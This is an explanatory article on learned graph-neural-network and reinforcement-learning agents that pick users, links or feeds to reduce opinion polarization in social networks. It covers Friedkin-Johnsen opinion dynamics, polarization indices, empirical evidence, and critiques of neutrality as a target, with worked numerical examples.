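# Using learned agents to moderate polarized social networks: intervention models, opinion dynamics and what evaluations have shown

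## What a learned moderation agent is meant to do

A learned moderation agent is a computer program that decides which parts of a social network to change so that the opinions people express become less polarized. It learns its decision rule by training on example networks, whereas older programs follow a rule that a researcher wrote by hand. The agent takes a map of the links between users, an estimate of each user's opinion on an issue, and a limit on the number of changes. It returns a list of users to approach, or of links or feeds to alter.

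The budget exists because changing minds is an arduous and costly process that may take a generation to show results, as Matakos, Terzi and Tsaparas (2017) write in *Measuring and moderating opinion polarization in social networks*. A platform or a public body can therefore reach only a few people and has to choose them well. In a network of 1,000 users with a budget of ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten, far too many to try one by one. Rules of thumb also run into difficulty. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Opinion Depolarization in Social Networks using GNNs*, describe the typical dilemma of whether to approach a user with an extreme opinion and few connections or a milder user in a highly polarized neighbourhood. Matakos and colleagues proved that both versions of the problem they studied are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only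 polynomially with the size of the network. Researchers therefore settle for good choices instead of perfect ones, and training an agent is one way to find them.

In this literature, to moderate a user is to make that user's opinion less extreme, whereas on most platforms moderation means removing posts or accounts that break the rules. Matakos and colleagues have in mind education, exposure to other viewpoints, or incentives, and their model represents the result by setting the user's opinion to zero, the neutral point on a scale from −1 to +1. The first user such an agent picks may be a committed partisan whose posts are courteous and accurate and break no rules. One intervention, node removal, resembles a ban because it deletes a user and all the user's links from the graph, but the agent chooses that user by opinion and position in the network, not for doing anything wrong.

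### Social graphs, echo chambers and filter bubbles

A social graph is a network whose nodes are users and whose links are follows, retweets or friendships. A follow shows whose posts a user can see, while a retweet usually signals approval, so the same thousand people may form two sharply separate camps in a retweet graph and a much more mixed group in a follow graph. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2016) treats retweets on a topic as endorsements and builds its graph from them.

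The opinion estimates are often coarse inferences from users' communities and connections. Matakos and colleagues infer them from users' membership in known communities or from the accounts they follow. *PACIFIER* (Liao, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), whose agent has the same name, starts from Twitter graphs already divided into two camps and assigns +1 to everyone in one camp and −1 to everyone in the other. Garimella and colleagues find such camps with an algorithm that uses only the pattern of links.

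An echo chamber is a group of users who are linked mostly to one another and hold similar opinions. Both conditions are necessary, as Matakos and colleagues illustrate with a graph of twenty users in two tight groups, where ten users hold +1 and ten hold −1. If each group holds a single opinion, the graph contains two echo chambers. If the same opinions are distributed at random among the users, the groups remain but are no longer echo chambers. A filter bubble forms when a platform's algorithm selects content that fits what a user already thinks, which narrows the range of views in the feed. A user with varied friends could therefore be in a filter bubble, and echo chambers could form on a platform with no ranking algorithm.

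Researchers still disagree about how common either condition is. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, finds no single accepted definition of an echo chamber and reports that conclusions depend heavily on how each study measures them. A literature review from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than people commonly assume and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Liao and colleagues' stated core assumption is that polarization comes from a structure of two echo chambers, so their agent addresses a condition that may well be absent from some networks.

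### Two senses of polarization

Opinion polarization is the distance between two camps that want different things, with few people holding positions in between. Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other political side. Researchers usually measure this dislike with surveys. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate their feelings towards a party or group, and questions about social distance, such as whether a marriage across party lines would make them uncomfortable. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* defines affective polarization as requiring both positive feeling towards one's own group and hostility towards the other.

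Distrust, avoidance and pleasure at the other side's misfortunes can grow between groups even when their positions hold steady or become more moderate, according to *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*. Political scientists also disagree about whether opinions have moved apart at all. Erdogan and colleagues recount a long-running dispute over American survey data, in which one side argues that voters' views have diverged and the other that voters have sorted themselves into the party that already matched their views.

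Moderation agents inspired by the work of Matakos and his colleagues try to reduce opinion polarization. They usually aim to lower the polarization index, the mean of the squared opinions that users express, which is zero when everyone expresses the neutral view. The index does not measure hostility between the two sides, so an agent could lower it substantially without reducing that hostility.

### Graph neural networks and reinforcement learning

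A graph neural network keeps a short list of numbers for each node of a graph and refines those lists in rounds, called layers. Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks*, break a layer into steps: each node gathers its neighbours' numbers, combines them, for example by adding them up, and feeds the result into a learned function that updates the node's own numbers. One common form, which Wang and colleagues give, is

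$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma(W_1 h_i + W_2 m_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the list for user $i$, $m_i$ combines the neighbours' lists, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function.

For example, suppose there are three users, A, B and C, with B linked to both of the others. A and B hold +1 and C holds −1. Each user's list contains only that number, $m_i$ is the neighbours' average, both weights are one half, and $\sigma$ is left out. After one layer, A is still at 1 because its only neighbour agrees with it, while B has fallen to 0.5 and C has risen to 0. After the second layer, A drops to 0.75 because C's opposing view has reached it through B, even though A and C aren't linked. With more layers, each user's numbers reflect a wider neighbourhood.

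This suits the task because a user's value as a target depends on the surrounding network as well as the user's own opinion. A final step turns each user's numbers into a score, and the agent picks the user with the highest score. The model applies the same weights to every node, so one trained on graphs of fifty users can also run on a graph of a hundred thousand, though only a test can show whether it performs well at that size.

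Reinforcement learning is a way to train an agent whose choices have later consequences. As *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes it, the agent observes the state of its surroundings at each step, performs an action, receives a numeric reward and moves to a new state. By trial and error it learns a policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. For an agent that picks users, the state is the graph together with the opinions and a record of the users already picked. Each action picks one more user, and the reward is higher when less polarization remains.

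*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the best policy as the one with the largest expected sum of rewards. A greedy method instead always takes the step with the largest immediate gain. Suppose polarization starts at 100. Picking Ann first lowers it to 70, and the best second pick then lowers it to 60. Picking Bob first lowers it only to 75, but the best second pick then lowers it to 40. A greedy method starts with Ann. If the reward at each step is minus the remaining polarization, the rewards add up to −130 starting with Ann and −115 starting with Bob, so training pushes the policy towards Bob.

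Liao and colleagues train their agent by trial and error in a simulation based on the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which users repeatedly average their private opinion with the opinions their neighbours voice. After each pick, the simulation calculates everyone's new opinion and uses the result to determine the reward. The agent therefore learns which picks work in the model, and what it learns will apply to real people only to the extent that the model describes them accurately.

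### From hand-designed algorithms to learned agents

The algorithmic work took shape in 2017. Garimella and colleagues published a method (first posted in November 2016) for finding a few new links between opposing camps that would most reduce a controversy score, allowing for the chance that users ignore the recommendation. Matakos and colleagues defined ModerateInternal, the problem of choosing *k* users whose private opinions become neutral, and ModerateExpressed, in which the *k* users voice a neutral opinion whatever they privately think. That December, Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, asked which network structure would keep both polarization and disagreement between neighbours low. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) covers later studies of link recommendation in this line of work, including a comparison of how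 popular recommendation algorithms affect conflict.

In all of these, researchers worked out the selection procedure themselves from the mathematics of the problem. The procedure for ModerateExpressed that matters most for later work is a greedy one called GreedyExt. For each pick, it tries every remaining user in turn, setting that user's voiced opinion to zero and recalculating everyone else's, then keeps the user who produced the biggest drop in polarization. Choosing 50 users out of 5,000 this way takes nearly 250,000 recalculations.

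Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a graph neural network to predict those drops, so that one pass of the network replaces a round of trial calculations. They first posted the work in December 2024 and published it in April 2026. Because their network learns to imitate GreedyExt, it also considers only one pick at a time.

PACIFIER followed, as a preprint in February 2026 and a conference paper that November. It also uses a graph neural network, and one of its two versions uses reinforcement learning to learn to value a pick by what it makes possible later. *Opinion shaping in social networks using reinforcement learning* (2019) had already proposed reinforcement-learning algorithms for choosing whom to convince in a targeted advertising campaign, so that imitation would spread pro-social behaviour as far as possible. But drawing two camps towards the middle is a different goal from pushing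 a whole population towards one opinion, and may require choosing different users.

### What an agent can change

Agents that pick which users to target rely on someone else to persuade those users. Mylonas and Spyropoulos separate whom to target from how to depolarize them, and address only the first question. Their model assumes that the chosen user's opinion goes to zero, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a real person listens without changing their opinion.

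Other agents change links or feeds, which a platform controls. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *H-NeiFi*, treat each ordinary user in a simulated network as a separate learning agent and train them to filter, step by step, which of the user's existing contacts remain visible. The method hides contacts temporarily and never adds any, because, they argue, people tend to resist new links to strangers with opposing views but rarely notice when a contact goes quiet. If they are right, users may not notice the intervention, which is a reason for unease. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), whose subtitle includes the word "manipulation", describes an agent that acts through a recommender, with a reward that falls as users' opinions move away from a chosen target. In both systems the operator sets the target, and nothing in the training method requires it to be the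 neutral point, so the same technique could be used to reduce polarization or to steer users toward an opinion the operator prefers.

Agents that talk to users do the persuading themselves. *Towards Opinion Shaping* (2024) applies deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to bots that interact with users. A single system decides both whom to approach and what to say to them, and it needs no human intermediary.

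People who build or evaluate a learned moderation agent work in roughly the same order. They start with a model of how opinions form and an index of polarization for the agent to lower. They then choose an intervention. Moderating or removing selected users is the simplest to formalize, while changing links or feeds adds complications. Once they have defined the intervention, they can train the policy in simulation. A policy that does well there lowers an index inside a model. Evidence that the model describes real people has to come from richer simulated users and, above all, from experiments on live platforms. People on the network might still reject an intervention that passes those tests if they knew about it, so assessing risks and safeguards requires judgement that no index can supply.

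## Modelling opinions and measuring polarization

The agents that pick users use the opinion model and polarization index of Matakos and colleagues, who based the index on a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Each user $i$ has an internal opinion $s_i$, which stays fixed, and an expressed opinion $z_i$, which moves. Both lie between −1 and +1. In every round, users replace what they express with an average of their own internal opinion and whatever their neighbours currently express:

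$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{1 + d_i}\left(s_i + \sum_{j} w_{ij} z_j\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$, or zero if they aren't linked, $d_i$ is the total strength of user $i$'s links, and the user's internal opinion has a weight of one. The rounds continue until nothing changes. At that point, multiplying out the fraction leaves one linear equation for each user, and together the equations read

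$$(I + L)\,z = s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = (I + L)^{-1} s$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $L$ is the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each user's total link weight on the diagonal and $-w_{ij}$ in the entry for users $i$ and $j$.

A network has only one such resting point. The algebraic reason, given by Musco and colleagues, is that every eigenvalue of $I + L$ is at least 1, so the matrix always has an inverse. A simpler argument supposes that a network had two resting points and looks at the user whose expressed opinion differs most between them. That user's internal opinion is the same in both, so the difference must come from the neighbours. But no neighbour's opinion differs by more, and the neighbours carry only part of the weight in the average, so the user's difference would have to be smaller than itself, which is impossible. Liao and colleagues extend the result to users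 who give their internal opinions different weights, as long as every weight is above zero. This is convenient for training an agent, because each intervention has exactly one predicted outcome, with no random noise.

Suppose four users form a line, each linked to the next, with every link weight equal to 1 and internal opinions +1, +1, −1, −1. User 1's expressed opinion settles where $2z_1 = 1 + z_2$, and user 2's where $3z_2 = 1 + z_1 + z_3$. By symmetry, $z_3 = -z_2$, so the second equation becomes $4z_2 = 1 + z_1$. Solving the two equations gives $z = (5/7,\ 3/7,\ -3/7,\ -5/7)$. All four users express milder opinions than they privately hold. The two in the middle soften most because each is linked to someone from the other side.

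Matakos and colleagues also explain the result as a random walk that can start at any user. At each user, including the first, the walk stops with a probability equal to the weight that user puts on their own opinion, and records their internal opinion. Otherwise it moves to a neighbour. The starting user's expressed opinion is the average of the opinions recorded over many such walks. In the example, a walk from user 1 stops at users 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 13/21, 5/21, 2/21 and 1/21. It therefore records +1 with probability 18/21 and −1 with probability 3/21, which gives an average of 5/7, as before. In this model, users express strong opinions when most walks that start from them end at people who privately agree with them.

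*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) sets out a more general version, in which each person has a susceptibility between 0 and 1. Someone at 0 never moves from a fixed starting view, or "prejudice", which may come from the media as well as the person's own history. Someone at 1 only averages other people's opinions. The version that moderation agents use has no separate susceptibility, so a user's number of links determines it. With all weights equal to 1, a user with one link has a susceptibility of 1/2, and a user with 27 links has a susceptibility of 27/28. Matakos and colleagues set every weight to 1 on all their real networks, including a network of political blogs that averages 27 links per blog. This makes the most connected participants the most easily swayed, which is a doubtful assumption for prominent political bloggers.

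### Measuring polarization

As a formula, the polarization index is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2$$

For the four users, the index is (25 + 9 + 9 + 25)/(4 × 49) = 17/49, or about 0.35. If the same people stood in the order +1, −1, +1, −1, they would express 3/7, −1/7, 1/7 and −3/7, and the index would drop to 5/49, or about 0.10. Their private opinions and the number of links would be the same, but all of each user's neighbours would hold the opposite private opinion.

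Matakos and colleagues also show that a high index requires both separate communities and opinions that line up with them. In the twenty-user graph they use to illustrate an echo chamber, the index is 0.30 when each of the two tight groups holds a single opinion. It drops to 0.03 when the opinions are scattered at random between the groups, the same value as when the links are random and there are no groups.

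There is no obvious threshold for a high polarization index in real networks, so Matakos and colleagues built a baseline for each one. They kept the graph fixed, randomly reassigned the same opinions among its nodes 100 times, and averaged the resulting indices.

| Network | Index | Average after random reassignment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendships in a karate club that split in two | 0.089 | 0.022 | 4.0 |
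| Political books that customers bought together | 0.107 | 0.007 | 15 |
| Political blogs | 0.029 | 0.012 | 2.4 |
| Twitter followers of Clinton and Trump | 0.012 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| Twitter users, political hashtags | 0.028 | 0.005 | 5.6 |
| Same Twitter users, non-political hashtags | 0.0049 | 0.0044 | 1.1 |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison because they use the same follower graph of 18,890 users. In the first, a user's opinion depends on whether they tweeted #maga or #imwithher, the slogans of the Trump and Clinton campaigns, and in the second, on whether they tweeted #halloween or #walkingdead. The political hashtags give an index of 0.028, more than five times the baseline, while the non-political ones give 0.0049, close to the baseline. Since the graph is the same, the difference can only come from how opinions are distributed across it.

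In the row for Clinton and Trump followers, the index barely exceeds the random level, even though the two candidates fought a bitter election. Perhaps following a politician is a poor sign of supporting one. A polarized subject does not guarantee a high index, and the way a researcher infers opinions can matter as much as the subject.

The real-network values are not comparable with the 0.30 of the twenty-user graph. For the real data, Matakos and colleagues subtracted the mean opinion and divided by the range, so opinions in an evenly split network run from −½ to +½ and the index is a quarter of the size. The index also depends on link weights. If each link in the line of four users had a weight of 10 instead of 1, the index would fall from 0.35 to about 0.02, even with the same private opinions and still only one link between the two camps. A modeller who overestimates how much people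 influence each other will therefore underestimate the initial polarization.

Musco and colleagues use the variance of expressed opinions, which measures distance from the average opinion instead of from zero. The two measures are equal when opinions average zero, as in the line of four, but can otherwise move in opposite directions. Matakos and colleagues give the case of two linked users who hold −1 and +1. They express −1/3 and +1/3, for an index of 1/9. If the first user becomes privately neutral, the pair express 1/3 and 2/3. The index rises to 5/18 because both users now lean the same way, while the variance falls from 1/9 to 1/36. Most people would say that the two users had moved closer together, which is consistent with the fall in variance.

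Disagreement is the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two users' expressed opinions, multiplied by the weight of the link. It measures friction between connected users and can be lowest when polarization is highest. In an example from Musco and colleagues, three people hold opinions 0, 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a platform can add one link. Linking the two who agree creates no disagreement but leaves polarization, the sum of squared distances from the average opinion, at 0.667. Linking one of them to the third person reduces polarization to 0.222 but creates a disagreement of 0.111. A recommender that minimized only disagreement would add the first link, which is why Musco and colleagues minimize the sum of polarization and disagreement.

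The random-walk controversy score uses no opinions at all. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, build a graph of the users who discuss a topic and have an algorithm split it into two sides, X and Y. They then mark the best-connected users on each side and start random walks from both sides, stopping each one when it reaches a marked user. The score is

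$$RWC = P_{XX}P_{YY} - P_{YX}P_{XY}$$

where $P_{AB}$ is the probability that a walk began on side A, given that it ended on side B. If 90% of the walks that end on each side also began there, the score is 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80. If walks cross as often as they stay, it is zero.

This score separated ten controversial Twitter topics from ten uncontroversial ones better than any alternative Garimella and colleagues tried, and two older measures failed to separate them. It was less reliable on other data. The karate club scored only 0.11 even though its members had split into two factions, while retweets about two New York sports teams, which earlier researchers had classed as uncontroversial, scored 0.34. Garimella and colleagues suggest that the club, with 34 members, may be too small for the method. Given the follower graph in the hashtag comparison, the score would also be the same for #maga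 and #imwithher as for #halloween and #walkingdead, and more data would not fix this.

### Bounded confidence and biased assimilation

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people give a neighbour's opinion the same weight however far it is from their own, whereas in bounded-confidence models they listen only to people whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of theirs, called the confidence bound. *Opinion dynamics* describes one version in which everyone updates at once and another in which people meet in pairs and move towards each other if their opinions are close enough. The population reaches consensus when the bound is wide, but if the bound is below a critical value, opinions split into clusters that no longer affect one another.

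A confidence bound would change an intervener's plans considerably. Suppose the line of four users has a bound of 0.5. The middle link joins +1 to −1, so those two users ignore each other and all four keep their initial opinions. If an intervener persuaded user 2 to become neutral, everyone on the +1 side would soften under Friedkin-Johnsen. Under bounded confidence, user 2 would be a full point from both neighbours and influence neither. If user 2 moved only to +0.6, user 1 would still listen, so small steps by several people could achieve more than one complete conversion. *Opinion dynamics* also notes that when opinions evolve quickly, the intermediate ones don't last long enough, and many people remain stuck in extreme clusters.

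Biased assimilation is the tendency to give more credit to evidence that favours what one already believes. Musco and colleagues point to work by Dandekar and colleagues, who showed that linear averaging models have trouble producing extreme polarization and proposed a non-linear model in their place. The idea is easiest to see on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is the midpoint. A neighbour at $y$ supplies $y$ units of support for a position and $1-y$ units against it. A user at $x$ multiplies the support by $x^b$ and the opposition by $(1-x)^b$, where $b$ is the strength of the bias, and then averages the result with their own view:

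$$x^{\text{new}} = \frac{x + x^b y}{1 + x^b y + (1-x)^b (1-y)}$$

With no bias ($b = 0$), a user at 0.8 who hears from a neutral neighbour at 0.5 moves to 0.65, the ordinary average. With $b = 1$ the user stays at 0.8, and with $b = 2$ the user moves outwards to about 0.84, because the favourable half of a balanced message counts for more than the unfavourable half. Creating neutral users would therefore leave their neighbours' opinions unchanged at $b = 1$ and make them more extreme at $b = 2$. An opponent at 0.2 would still bring the user down to about 0.73 at $b = 1$.

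Liao and colleagues say that their agent could work with other opinion models if a designer replaced the simulation and the reward. They acknowledge that bounded-confidence and biased-assimilation models may have no formula for the final opinions, or may have several possible end states, so that no single number describes an intervention's effect. An agent trained on the Friedkin-Johnsen model also relies on neutral people drawing their neighbours towards the centre, which may not happen under either of the other models.

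### How well the models predict real people

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has the strongest laboratory record. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) reports that Friedkin and Bullo describe it as the only such model supported by a sustained series of human-subject experiments. Friedkin co-invented the model, but the 2017 tutorial also describes it as experimentally validated for small and medium-size groups.

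*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes the design of the best-known test. Thirty groups of four people considered 15 issues, each a choice between a safe option and a riskier one with a high payoff. Participants stated the lowest level of confidence, from 0 to 1, at which they would take the risk. They also divided a pile of chips among themselves and the others to show how much weight each person's view had carried, which gave the experimenters a measured weight for every pair of people. A moderation agent on a platform has no comparable measurements, and setting every weight to 1 discards the part of the model that the experimenters took the most trouble to measure. The weights may also change over time. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, studied how influence within small deliberating groups evolves over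 a sequence of issues.

*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues, 2016) tested prediction more directly in a larger experiment, though with a simpler averaging model that has no fixed internal opinion. Online, 861 participants estimated the proportion of a colour in an image or the number of objects in a picture, then saw other people's answers and revised their own twice. The model moves each person some fraction of the way towards the group's average. On games not used to fit it, the model with one typical pair of fractions for the whole population cut the error in predicting final answers by 31% in the colour task and 18% in the counting task, compared with assuming that nobody changes their mind.

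Much of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues ran a control experiment to measure how much people's revisions vary in ways no model could capture, and they attribute more than two thirds of the model's error to that variation. Fitting a separate fraction for each person helped only when the researchers had more than five earlier games from that person. Most participants also gave the group less than half the weight, which is hard to reconcile with a unit-weight network, where a user with 27 links gives others 96% of it. The participants were estimating a colour, and people have more to defend in politics, so they may give others even less weight there.

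*Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* reports an experiment in which 59 people answered 15 factual questions, saw another participant's answer and confidence level, and could then revise their own. The study recorded confidence before and after, and found that a group's opinions can converge or split. The Friedkin-Johnsen model gives people a fixed weight on their own opinion, so it cannot represent someone who keeps the same answer but becomes surer of it.

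When opponents are brought into contact, disagreement might push them further apart, which none of these averaging models allows for. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports two studies of this. Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, on 31 issues in the first study and 20 in the second, and rated how much they would like a person. The researchers chose issues on which opinions varied widely and no answer was objectively right. Neither distance in opinion nor dislike drove people's opinions apart. This gives some support to models in which influence only draws opinions together, but a laboratory exchange lacks the audience and history of a quarrel on a public platform.

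Platform data cover far more people but show less about what they think. Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026), in *D-MODD*, followed 691,993 Twitter users through the climate debate of 2022. They built a retweet graph for each three-week window, moving forward a week at a time, and placed every user on an axis from climate denial at −2 to acceptance of climate change at +2. Then they measured where users at each position tended to move next. Users who moved away from −2 or +2 drifted back. The point near zero was unstable, and users close to it tended to move towards one camp or the other.

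If that holds for people's actual beliefs, a user whom an intervention has made neutral won't stay neutral for long. But the axis is based on whom people retweet, and they can change that without changing their minds. Achitouv and colleagues had a language model classify users' own posts, and the results matched the inferred camp for 96% of 576 users. That check covered users with clear positions, so it doesn't show what a position near zero means. The method also learned its axis from two groups of known partisans, which may have pushed users' inferred positions toward two poles. The pattern doesn't rule out the Friedkin-Johnsen model either, because users with fixed internal opinions in two camps would also return to their own side after moving away from it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to bring users to a neutral position and watch what they did next.

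Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, looked for signs of bounded confidence in three datasets from Reddit and Twitter. For each user, they measured the range of opinions among the people the user replied to or followed, and compared it with the range in networks with shuffled links. The real ranges were narrower, with a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in the two reply networks. The tendency to connect with people close to one's own opinion was strongest in the follower networks. These results would be expected if people ignored distant opinions, but also if they chose like-minded contacts and then never influenced each other. A study of links at one point in time can't distinguish the two explanations.

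The laboratory evidence supports the general idea that people move partway towards others' views while holding on to their own. None of these studies tests the model at the scale and with the weights that moderation agents use. They also don't test the model's most important prediction for an intervener, which is how far the effect of changing one person spreads to people who have no direct contact with that person.

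### How common echo chambers are

In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 129 studies and found that 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. These differences are largely associated with method. Researchers who map links and interactions tend to find echo chambers, while those who survey people or look at everything they read and watch tend not to.

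Both kinds of study may be right. A person can retweet only one side and still see the other side's posts, read a newspaper and argue with relatives. In their survey, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish what a platform shows people from what they prefer, and cite research on Facebook in which both users' choices and the ranking algorithm reduced contact with opposing views. Moderation agents see only links, so they may overestimate how separate the camps are. Retweet graphs are the kind of evidence that most readily shows two separate camps, and they leave out the rest of people's lives, where the camps may overlap.

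The count of 76 to 26 shouldn't be read as odds, either. Hartmann and colleagues found that the research concentrates heavily on the United States, where two-party politics suits a scale with two ends. In a country with six parties and several cross-cutting disputes, citizens' opinions may not fit on a single scale, in which case the index wouldn't measure anything meaningful.

### Is zero a neutral target?

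An agent that minimizes the polarization index treats zero, the midpoint of the opinion scale, as the best opinion for everyone to hold. This is plainly wrong on some questions. The scale that Achitouv and colleagues built runs from denying climate change to accepting it, so moving well-informed users to its midpoint would lower the index but leave them less well informed. On questions of rights, the midpoint can be unjust. If one group demands the vote and another wants to withhold it, settling on a position between them does not make the outcome fair.

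Matakos and colleagues define the moderate stance, zero, as the average opinion in the network, so its position depends on which users are in the data. Their political-hashtag network has 12,281 users on the #imwithher side and 6,612 on the #maga side, which puts the average at +0.30 on the original scale. After rescaling, each #imwithher user holds +0.35 and each #maga user −0.65. The smaller camp counts as nearly twice as extreme as the larger one purely because it is smaller.

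The goal of reducing polarization is also open to objection. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that democracy depends on open conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to take part, and that a politics of consensus tends to hide the people who lose from it. Campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage divided people who had been comfortable with the status quo. An index of the kind used here would have recorded those campaigns as a deterioration, and an agent trained on it might well have selected their leading advocates for moderation.

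Defenders of depolarization answer that they are not trying to abolish disagreement. Matakos and colleagues describe the harm as a separation into sides that have little communication with or understanding of each other, which they consider corrosive to democracy. In the random-walk interpretation, a user's expressed opinion is zero when positive and negative opinions are equally easy to reach from that user's position, so zero represents balanced exposure to both sides and doesn't imply that the truth lies halfway. Most people would welcome the intended methods, such as education and exposure to other viewpoints, in a healthy public debate. A defender could also drop zero as the target and minimize the variance of opinions instead, as Musco and colleagues do, which lets a population settle wherever its average lies.

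Switching to variance removes the fixed midpoint but still counts any agreement as success, including agreement on something false. Wanting people to hear all sides is a more persuasive justification, but the index is a poor measure of whether they have. Someone who has listened carefully to every side and still holds +1 adds as much to the polarization index as someone at +1 who has listened to nobody. ModerateInternal also sets the chosen users' private opinions to zero, which goes well beyond making sure they have heard the other side. If a fair hearing is the aim, it would make more sense to measure which views reach people and whether they can state their opponents' case, and to leave their conclusions alone.

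## Moderating or removing selected users

The simplest agents choose people, so their designers first have to specify what happens to the people an agent chooses. If $T$ is a set of $k$ users and $\pi(z_T)$ is the polarization index after everyone's opinions have settled again, the task is to find

$$\min_{|T| = k} \pi(z_T)$$

ModerateInternal sets the internal opinions of the users in $T$ to zero, but their expressed opinions still respond to their neighbours. ModerateExpressed holds those expressed opinions at zero, whatever the neighbours express. After node removal, Liao and colleagues average the index over the remaining users.

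### Persuasion, incentives and suspension

On a platform, ModerateInternal would mean persuading users. The model assumes that persuasion is complete and permanent, so a user at +1 moves to exactly 0 and stays there. It also assumes that nobody else's internal opinion changes, even that of a close friend who hears the same arguments second-hand. Every user is equally easy to persuade in the model, although a campaigner with a public reputation at stake would presumably take more effort than a casual supporter. Liao and colleagues partly address this with a version that gives each user a cost. A gentler approach, which *Towards Consensus* (2022) mentions among related work, shifts everyone's opinion slightly instead of converting a few people.

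ModerateExpressed corresponds to an incentive, such as a platform paying a popular account to present both sides of an issue. The account holder's private view doesn't matter, but the effect lasts only as long as the incentive. The model assumes that the audience keeps giving the account the same weight, but followers who came for partisan posts might leave or discount posts they recognize as paid for.

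Mathematically, holding a user's expressed opinion at zero amounts to making the user privately neutral and perfectly stubborn. Part of the effect comes from the stubbornness. *Do Stubborn Users Always Cause More Polarization and Disagreement?* (2024) found that more stubbornness usually goes with a higher total of polarization and disagreement, but that the total can fall when the users made more stubborn are neutral or disagree with most of the people around them. A platform might therefore benefit from supporting people who already hold moderate views, without having to change anyone's mind.

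Modeling a suspension as node removal assumes that nobody takes over the user's role and that the remaining users neither protest nor form new links. Real suspensions don't always fit these assumptions, and banned users may move to another platform. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) discusses this in the case of Gettr.

### A network of twelve users

The three interventions behave differently in a small example network. Two hubs are linked to each other, and each has five followers with no other links. One hub and its followers hold the opinion +1, the other hub and its followers hold −1, and all weights are 1.

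Let $h$ and $f$ be the expressed opinions of the positive hub and its followers. By symmetry, the other camp expresses $-h$ and $-f$. A follower has one neighbour, so $2f = 1 + h$. The hub has six, so $7h = 1 + 5f - h$. These equations give $h = 7/11$ and $f = 9/11$, and the index is

$$\frac{10 \times (9/11)^2 + 2 \times (7/11)^2}{12} = 0.625$$

Now suppose that an intervener holds the positive hub's expressed opinion at zero. Its followers average their own +1 with the hub's 0 and express 1/2. On the other side, the hub's expressed opinion $b$ satisfies $7b = -1 + 5(b-1)/2$, which gives $b = -7/9$, and its followers express −8/9. The index falls to

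$$\frac{5 \times (1/2)^2 + (7/9)^2 + 5 \times (8/9)^2}{12} = 0.484$$

The same kind of calculation gives the other results.

| Intervention on one user | Follower | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Internal opinion set to zero | 0.545 | 0.555 |
| Expressed opinion held at zero | 0.527 | 0.484 |
| User removed | 0.607 | 1.000 |

The hub is the better choice for ModerateExpressed but slightly worse than a follower for ModerateInternal, even though hubs reach more people. In this model, every user's internal opinion has the same total effect on the opinions the network expresses, and only the distribution of that effect differs. For a follower, 56% of the effect falls on the follower's own expressed opinion and 9% on the opposing camp. For a hub, the shares are 23% and 18%. Neutralizing the hub's internal opinion therefore removes more of the influence that was moderating the opposing camp.

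Removing a hub raises the index to its maximum. The hub's five followers lose their only link and go back to expressing +1, while the opposing camp loses its only contact with a different view and goes back to −1, so everyone left expresses an extreme opinion. Banning a prominent partisan could therefore cut the only connection through which the two camps were moderating each other.

Adding one link between followers in opposite camps lowers the index to 0.487, almost as far as holding a hub at zero does, and it does not require persuading or paying anyone.

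Moderating a user can also have a side effect that the polarization index does not measure. Musco and colleagues object that ModerateInternal ignores disagreement between neighbours, and the same is true of ModerateExpressed. When the positive hub moves to zero, polarization falls by 23%, but total disagreement falls only from 1.95 to 1.92. Most of the disagreement is no longer between the two hubs but between the neutral hub and its own followers, who might well see it as a traitor.

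An intervener who can persuade two users lowers the index more by choosing one from each camp. Neutralizing the internal opinions of one positive and one negative follower lowers it to 0.460, compared with 0.480 for two followers from the same camp. When both come from the same camp, the other camp faces less opposition, so its members express stronger opinions.

### When neutralizing a user raises the index

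ModerateInternal can raise the polarization index even as it lowers the variance. This happens in the earlier example of two linked users with internal opinions −1 and +1 when the intervention makes one of them privately neutral. ModerateExpressed has the same effect on a smaller scale. Holding the negative user's expressed opinion at zero raises the index from 1/9 to 1/8, while the variance drops from 1/9 to 1/16.

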